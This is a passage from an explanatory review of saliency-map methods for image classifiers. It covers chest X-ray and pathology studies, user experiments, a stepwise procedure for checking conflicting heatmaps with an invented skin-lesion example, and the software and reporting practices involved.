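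Two further tests measured how similar the maps stay when the model changes. **Repeatability** compares maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 models, and **reproducibility** compares maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. XRAI did best on both, with SSIM values for repeatability and reproducibility of 0.64 and 0.49 on pneumothorax, and 0.84 and 0.75 on pneumonia. Grad-CAM exceeded the study's minimum standard of 0.5 on both tests for pneumonia but on neither for pneumothorax.

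These scores are hard to interpret as measures of quality, because faithful maps of two networks may differ, and a map that depends little on the weights will be repeatable. XRAI's results fit the second case. The study's upper benchmark for pneumothorax was an SSIM of 0.976 between the outputs of two networks trained to outline it. That figure may be inflated, because outlines of small areas leave most of the image blank, which raises SSIM.

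All eight methods failed at least one test, and the study recommends using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. That is sound advice, but it does not settle whether a saliency map can help someone judge a classifier's answer.

### Can a map warn of an error at a new hospital?

Chapagai and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of 12 possible findings per X-ray (fewer at Stanford). When a network flagged a finding, it was wrong 47 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the network and hospital, so there were many errors that a map could reveal.

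They reduced each map to one number, its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's positive importance inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

The chest region is a slightly enlarged outline around the lungs and heart. If it covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the importance, E is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and for this region a map entirely inside it scores 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Dividing by the region's size adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

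Enrichment (E) can reveal when a map highlights a corner tag or the patient's shoulder. But if the disease is in the left lung and the map highlights only the right one, E still takes its highest possible value. E measures only whether the map is loosely plausible anatomically, and a radiologist could judge more than that by eye.

The researchers tested localisation separately, on 520 findings from the benchmark that Saporta's team had created. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5 per cent of findings on the DenseNet and 38.1 per cent on the transformer, while the radiologists' points fell inside it for 88.8 per cent. Results varied widely between findings. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM located 96 per cent of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5 per cent of pleural thickening in the Hanoi images.

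To see whether enrichment could identify wrong flags, Chapagai and colleagues computed its AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. They compared enrichment with the model's margin, which is how far its logit lies from the cut-off for flagging. They also fitted an error detector on half the NIH test patients, using the margin and the model's consistency when the X-ray is mirrored, and measured what adding enrichment changed:

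| Network | Hospital | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

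The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any hospital, and the same holds for findings the network did not flag. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm arises when the network finds strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

Enrichment alone was informative for the DenseNet on the Hanoi images, but adding it made the detector worse. On the NIH images, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. On the Hanoi images, the relation was reversed. LIME and SHAP enrichment shifted in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

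Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases. If maps for enlarged hearts are always concentrated, enrichment will appear to predict correctness at a hospital where most enlarged-heart flags are correct, even if it doesn't help distinguish the correct flags from the wrong ones. When each finding is considered separately, DenseNet enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals, with median scores of 0.51 for NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi.

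For the DenseNet in Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of all flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margin reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3 per cent.

Enrichment was more useful for missed findings, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital. In these exploratory analyses, the scores then rose by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. A hospital with labelled cases could also use them to retune the cut-offs, which seems more urgent because, with the NIH cut-offs, the DenseNet caught less than 1 per cent of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, although it still ranked those images well.

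### Which methods agreed depended on the network

Chapagai and colleagues also correlated the enrichment of Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (Expected Gradients) maps on up to 500 X-rays per hospital. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, with Spearman correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME's correlations with them were only 0.06 to 0.45. On the transformer, LIME and SHAP correlated at 0.51 to 0.62, while Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22.

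A majority vote would therefore have rejected LIME on one network and Grad-CAM on the other. As with the stability reversal on chest X-rays, a conclusion about a method holds only for the models used to test it. Noise in LIME is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because LIME ran with the same settings on the transformer and agreed with SHAP reasonably well there. These correlations are also weak evidence that the maps highlight the same spots, since two maps can have the same enrichment while highlighting opposite lungs.

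The study's negative result has limits. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some apparent false alarms there may be real findings, though panels of radiologists labelled the images from the other two sites. Enrichment is also only one way to summarise a map, and another measure, such as disagreement between methods, might work better as a warning. Most importantly, no radiologist took part as a reader. The study shows that a fixed rule based on enrichment adds almost nothing beyond the model's confidence, but it did not test whether radiologists would make better decisions if they read the map alongside the X-ray.

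### What people learn from a map

User studies can measure whether people like a map, whether it helps them understand the model, and whether it helps them make correct decisions, but success on one of these measures does not imply success on another.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured the first two. They recruited information and communication technology graduates online and randomly assigned each to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The paper gives the final sample size as 166 in one place and 168 in another. About half had no experience with saliency maps, so everyone first read an explanation and passed a comprehension test.

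Each participant then worked through 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 classifies correctly. They also predicted whether it would be right on each of six further photographs. The table gives their results together with three of the seven computed measures:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
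|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the map, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for the six photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

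Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users estimated the accuracy significantly better than both other groups. Their predictions for single photographs were also significantly better than those of LIME users, but not significantly better than those of Guided Backpropagation users. A survey of satisfaction alone would have missed these differences.

The advantage was small, and it may have come partly from how the maps were displayed. The Grad-CAM heatmap lay over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME map showed the photograph only faintly, and the Guided Backpropagation map had no photograph behind it. All groups could see the original image above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the locations themselves.

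The experiment also had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the three helped. The standard ResNet-50 is right on about three quarters of ImageNet photographs. If the six photographs per class were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, compared with the error rate of 37 per cent in the experiment.

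### Do computed measures predict what helps people?

Grad-CAM users did best at estimating accuracy, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven computed measures. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that it may suit regulatory audits and other settings where faithfulness matters most. This advice is risky because Guided Backpropagation failed the original randomisation check.

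Within each group, the researchers also tested whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better. Two measures mostly behaved as hoped:

- A rise of 0.1 in the share of the map inside the object's box went with errors that were 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation.
- A deletion score that was 0.1 lower, and therefore better, went with errors that were 4.3 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation and 2.4 points smaller for LIME.

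Other measures were related to performance in the opposite direction from the one expected. For LIME, classes with better insertion scores had larger errors. For Grad-CAM and LIME, participants did better on classes where small changes to the image altered the map more.

One of the puzzling results may come from reading a score in the wrong direction. The study used two measures of how concise a map is, entropy and sparseness, and treated low values of both as concise, but the two measures ranked the three methods in exactly opposite order. This would be expected if the sparseness score rises as a map becomes more concentrated, as the Gini index does. Guided Backpropagation would then score best on five of the seven measures, and the sparseness result for Guided Backpropagation and LIME would no longer be surprising, because more concentrated maps went with better estimates.

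The associations are also less certain than their p-values indicate. Each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated dozens of answers about the same three maps as independent evidence. Some properties of a class can also affect both how easy it is to judge and how it scores on the measures. For example, insertion scores tend to be high when the network is very confident about a class, whatever the map highlights. The study is good evidence that the computed measures cannot replace a user test, but weak evidence about which of them comes closest.

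### Pathologists' preferences

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists at a German hospital to rate saliency maps for a network that assigns Gleason grades to prostate cancer. These grades describe how abnormal the tissue's growth pattern looks. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of ten slides, comparing Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient.

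Grad-CAM++ ranked first in 66 per cent of evaluations, and Grad-CAM most often came second. On a five-point scale, Grad-CAM++ averaged 3.89 for being transparent and understandable, against 3.14 for Guided Backpropagation and 3.25 for the plain gradient. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologist agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 that they made the system more trustworthy.

Each method produced an overlay for each grade and a general overlay that averaged over the grades. A software error inverted Grad-CAM's general overlay, so it highlighted the areas that should have been dark, but Grad-CAM still came second. The pathologists preferred the single-grade overlays in 33 of the 44 evaluations of Grad-CAM, so they may have relied on those. But they preferred them almost as often for Grad-CAM++ (31 of 44), whose general overlay was correct, so the inversion does not seem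 to have put many of them off. Manz and colleagues interpret the ranking as a preference for maps that highlight broad regions. Someone could like that style without noticing that the highlighting is wrong.

The colours also confused participants, because pathologists usually associate red with malignant tissue and the general overlay used it for high importance. Participants struggled to distinguish the network's grade from the explanation of it, so some of their answers may have been about the grading itself.

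The study cannot show whether the maps improved grading because it had no condition without maps and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. It also used slides that the network had generally graded correctly, so there were few errors to catch. The 44 evaluations came from only 15 people, some of whom rated up to five slides, so the statistical results are less certain than they appear. The pathologists, like the data scientists who chose explanations by intuition, had no way to check the maps against the model.

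### Does a map improve decisions?

There is less evidence on how saliency maps affect people's decisions, and it is less encouraging. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed no better with a model's prediction and saliency maps than with the prediction alone. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. In the study of dog-breed classifiers with hidden shortcuts, SmoothGrad maps did not help people reject the faulty classifiers.

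A trial that reports only overall accuracy can make a map look helpful when it is not. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases correctly, and doctors accept its answer 80 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong. They will be correct in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases. If a convincing heatmap makes them accept right and wrong answers alike 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent, but they catch only 10 per cent of the model's errors instead of 20. The heatmap has made them trust the model more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A trial therefore needs a group that sees the prediction without a map, and should report results separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.

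## A procedure for comparing methods before relying on a heatmap

*Explainability*, a Carpentries Incubator lesson on chest X-ray models, compares Grad-CAM++ with Score-CAM and finds that they sometimes "disagree wildly". It sensibly advises readers to understand their model, their data and the algorithm, but gives them no way to choose between conflicting maps.

Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. They then recommend comparing the methods' baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and estimating each method's numerical error with a larger computing budget. They count a difference as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. The procedure below includes the same checks and then tests whether the model depends on the regions where the methods disagree.

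### The steps in order

1. Write down the question and the exact score to explain, including the class, the crop of the image, and whether the score is a logit or a probability. "Why melanoma?" concerns one logit, while "why melanoma rather than an ordinary mole?" concerns the difference between two. This step rules out false disagreements between maps of different quantities.
2. Choose at least one method from each family that suits the network. For a CNN with a pooling head, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME would do. If the model is behind a web service, only perturbation methods are possible. Using several families makes a shared fault less likely, unless they all treat black as absent.
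3. Fix the settings before making any map of the disputed image. These include the layer, baseline, fill, number of samples, treatment of signs and cut-off. Bitew and colleagues fixed their cut-offs before evaluating the test images, then varied them to see whether the results held. This rules out choosing settings because the map looks good.
4. Measure how much each method varies on its own. Run LIME or RISE at least five times with different seeds, and compare Integrated Gradients with a run that uses many more steps. This rules out mistaking noise for a disagreement between methods.
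5. Run the randomisation check on a few dozen images. It rules out methods that give the same map for a model that has learned nothing.
6. Plant a feature like the one in dispute. Train one network that has to use it and another for which it carries no information about the class, confirm by editing images that the first network uses it, and compare the maps. This rules out methods that miss the feature when it matters or highlight it regardless. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text classifiers, with planted words, and note that the planted shortcut has to match the suspected one.
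7. Run a removal test on many images, with two fills that none of the methods used. As controls, include random rankings and each method's map of a different photograph. This rules out maps whose top pixels matter no more than the controls' do. If the better map changes with the fill, the test cannot choose between them.
8. Measure agreement on a few hundred images, then on the disputed one. If two methods usually correlate at 0.6 but at −0.1 on this image, the image is unusual. If they usually correlate at about 0, it is not, and the methods probably measure different things on this model.
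9. Edit the disputed regions and run the model again. This can rule out the claim that the score depends on a region, or the claim that it doesn't, as far as the edit itself is realistic.

Published experiments support steps 4 to 7 and step 9 separately. They include tests of LIME's sensitivity to the random seed and tests with edited horse photographs. They also show that step 6 needs the second network, because an edge filter could pass that step without it.

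Other parts are based on judgement, including the order of the steps, the number of images and the rule of one method per family. Sarpong and Commey say a consensus is emerging in biomedical work to report several methods in parallel, but this is expert opinion rather than an experimental result. None of the studies behind the individual steps tested the whole sequence.

### An invented case: the lesion or the ruler

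This case and its numbers are invented. A ResNet-50 assigns a melanoma logit to each photograph of a skin lesion and flags the photograph if the logit is above 0. One photograph, with a paper ruler along its left edge, has a logit of 3.0. Grad-CAM highlights the lesion, while Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline highlights the ruler.

The maps could differ even if the software is correct. The ruler's black marks on white differ sharply from a blurred baseline, so Integrated Gradients tends to highlight them. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a ruler that counted against melanoma would not appear on its map. A useful first check is to add up the signed Integrated Gradients scores over the ruler. If the total is negative, the two maps may not conflict.

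Suppose the total is positive and both methods pass the randomisation check. In the planted-feature test, a ruler covers 6 per cent of the image. Grad-CAM puts 35 per cent of its importance on the ruler in the network that has to use it, and 7 per cent in the comparison network. Integrated Gradients puts 48 per cent there in the first network and 45 per cent in the second. It highlights rulers whether or not they matter, so its map of the disputed photograph is weak evidence. Grad-CAM looks more trustworthy, but these results come from two other networks, and the network in use may behave differently.

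The edits test the network in use. One version of the photograph replaces the ruler with skin, and another covers the lesion with skin. Control versions cover equally large patches of plain skin in the same way. The lesion and the ruler need separate controls because their sizes differ, but for simplicity the table assumes that both give the same logit. Each row is a different possible result:

| Ruler removed | Lesion covered | Control patch covered | Conclusion |
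|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | −1.2 | 2.9 | The score depends on the lesion, with no sign that it depends on the ruler |
| −0.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | The score depends on the ruler and hardly on the lesion |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 | Both regions matter |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | Either region may be enough alone, or the evidence is elsewhere |
| 3.9 | −1.2 | 2.9 | The lesion supports melanoma and the ruler counts against it |
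| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Covering anything lowers the score, so try another fill |

When neither edit changes the score, the next step is to remove both regions at once. If the logit then falls to −1.0, either region alone was enough to keep the score up, as with the two boats. If it stays near 2.8, the evidence is elsewhere, perhaps in the surrounding skin or the overall colour of the photograph.

Removing both regions together is also useful when each affects the logit. In the third row, removing the ruler lowers the logit by 1.8 and covering the lesion lowers it by 2.6. If these effects add up, removing both gives 3.0 − 4.4 = −1.4. A logit of 0.2 would instead mean a joint loss of only 2.8, so some of the evidence counts only when both regions are present, as with the hull and the mast.

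In that row, either edit alone leaves the logit above 0. The ruler contributed to the score but didn't change the decision, because the network would still have flagged the photograph without it.

Several control patches are better than one, because they show how much the logit varies when the patch has no special importance. If a region were no different from 19 randomly placed controls, it would cause the largest drop of the 20 only 5 per cent of the time. The edits should also be repeated with a second fill. If the patient is still available, a new photograph without the ruler, taken with the same lighting and framing, is better than any fill.

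These results concern one photograph. To test whether the network has learned to treat rulers as a sign of melanoma, one can paste the ruler into photographs of harmless moles, with a blank strip of card as a control. If the ruler raises the melanoma logit by 1.6 on average and the card by 0.1, the network needs fixing even if the lesion explains the disputed prediction. A large drop in the logit when the lesion is covered doesn't show that the network uses the lesion properly, since the network may be responding to the lesion's size rather than its irregular border.

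### What to do with each result

In the table, "passed" means a method passed the randomisation and planted-feature tests and beat the controls in the removal test with both fills.

| Maps | Tests | Edits | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | All passed | The region matters | Show one map, label what it measures, and give the edited logits |
| Agree | All passed | No effect | Look for redundant regions before claiming that the model needs this one |
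| Agree | One method failed | The region matters | Drop the failed method and do not count its agreement as support |
| Differ | One method failed | Only the passing method's region matters | Show the passing method's map with the edited logits |
| Differ | All passed | Only one region matters | Show the map that marks it and mention the disagreement |
| Differ | All passed | Both regions matter | Show both maps side by side, without averaging them |
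| Agree or differ | All failed | Any clear result | Show no map and report the edits in words |
| Agree or differ | Any | Unclear, or no realistic edit is possible | Show no map as an explanation of this prediction |

If the edits reveal a shortcut such as the ruler, the network needs retraining, or at least should not be used on photographs that contain rulers, because choosing a better map doesn't remove the shortcut.

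A convincing map can make people accept wrong answers more often, so showing no map may be better. A sentence such as "covering the lesion lowers the score from 3.0 to −1.2, and removing the ruler has almost no effect" is clearer than a heatmap and easier to check. A map shown beside such a result is only an illustration, since the evidence comes from editing the image.

Disagreement between the maps can also be a reason to send a case to a person, as Bitew and colleagues suggest for malaria. Their measure requires an annotated box, which a new image lacks, so a separate test is needed to show whether disagreement identifies wrong predictions.

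### What the comparison costs

| Task for one image | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Tens to a few hundred forward and backward |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square and 8-pixel step | 441 forward |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 forward |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward |
| All edits in the lesion case | 83 forward |

The 83 runs consist of one on the original photograph and 41 for each of two fills, with three edited versions and 19 controls for each of the two region sizes making up the 41. The edits therefore need far less computation than a LIME map, although making them look realistic takes human effort. Someone with one doubtful prediction and little time can skip to the edits.

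A full comparison costs much more. Suppose it uses Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients with 200 steps and LIME with 1,000 copies. Counting a forward and backward pair as one run, the main parts need:

- 240,200 runs for maps of 200 images
- 120,000 runs for four further LIME maps of each of 30 images
- 108,090 runs for the randomisation check on 30 images with three seeds
- 48,000 runs for the removal test, with 20 steps, two fills and one control map per method

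The total is about 516,000 runs, or 17 minutes at 500 runs a second. LIME accounts for almost four-fifths of the runs. The total excludes the planted-feature test, which requires training two more networks.

The number of model runs alone does not predict a method's running time. Nishankar and colleagues measured 20.9 milliseconds per image for SmoothGrad and 31.9 for the plain gradient, even though SmoothGrad averages several gradients. How the software groups images into batches, and settings such as occlusion's step size, can affect running time more than the choice of method.

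### Software

Captum, a library for PyTorch models, includes Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion. Version 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*. The library's PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 as the minimum versions. Captum Insights, its visualisation tool, is no longer supported, so tutorials that use it may not work.

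For Integrated Gradients, Captum can check completeness by returning a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. The example on the package page uses an all-zero baseline, which the page describes as suitable for many tasks. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs" and prefer a blurred or mean image. Anyone adapting the example for photographs should therefore choose the baseline deliberately.

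Captum also offers LRP, but Nishankar and colleagues could not run it on any of their eight networks because each contained a component that Captum's version does not support. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit, a package built for LRP.

Quantus tests saliency maps rather than producing them. It offers more than 35 measures, including Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, according to PyPI's *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*. The latest version, 0.6.0, dates from 21 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *quantus*. The Quantus documentation notes that settings such as the choice of replacement pixels can change the ranking of methods.

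The pytorch-grad-cam package produces class activation maps for many CNNs and vision transformers, according to PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*. The package's guide, *Introduction*, shows how to run ROAD by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. Its example measures the change in softmax probability, so testing a logit map requires a different target.

Default processing can also discard information. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues takes the absolute value of every score and rescales each map from 0 to 1 before testing it. In the lesion case, losing the sign would hide whether the ruler counts for or against melanoma. Saving the raw maps avoids this problem, and recording the software versions lets others reproduce the maps.

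### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. They do not present it as a community standard. The table adapts the checklist to images and fills it in for the invented lesion case. The last two rows are additions, since the original has no separate items for agreement between methods or for edits.

| Item | What to state for an image | Lesion case |
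|---|---|---|
| R1. Model and score | Network, training images, class, logit or probability | ResNet-50 trained on skin photographs, melanoma logit |
| R2. Features and display | Pixels, cells or superpixels; colour channels, signs, smoothing and cut-off | Signed pixel scores, summed over channels and then over a 7 by 7 grid |
| R3. Baseline | Black, mean, blurred or sampled | Blur with σ = 30 pixels |
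| R4. Meaning of "absent" | Fill, and how the method chooses what to hide | Mean skin colour for LIME, each superpixel hidden with probability ½ |
| R5. Path or sampling | Path and steps, or number of copies | Straight path with 200 steps; 1,000 LIME copies |
| R6. Guarantees | Properties that hold for this method and layer | Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness; the finished Grad-CAM map does not |
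| R7. Error and randomness | Numerical error, seeds and agreement between runs | Error below 1%; five LIME runs, average correlation 0.80 |
| R8. Randomisation check | Similarity with and without signs, plus a chance level | Grad-CAM 0.08 with signs and 0.11 without; chance 0.05 |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Removal results for two fills with controls; change under slight noise | Grad-CAM beat both controls with both fills; largest change under noise 0.2 |
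| R10. Known faults | Faults likely in this setting | Blurred baseline favours the ruler's marks |
| Agreement | Measure, grid, typical value and value for this image | Spearman correlation, typically 0.6 and here −0.1 |
| Edits | Logits, fills and controls | Original 3.0, ruler removed 2.9, lesion covered −1.2, control 2.9 |

Readers need enough context to interpret the numbers. Sarpong and Commey's own image example, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, reports an insertion area of 0.74 but no random ranking to compare it with. It also omits how the map treats signs and colour channels, although they ask for the display settings in their second item. Their figure for numerical error is more useful because they state the reference. The map with 200 steps differs by less than 1 per cent from one with 2,000.
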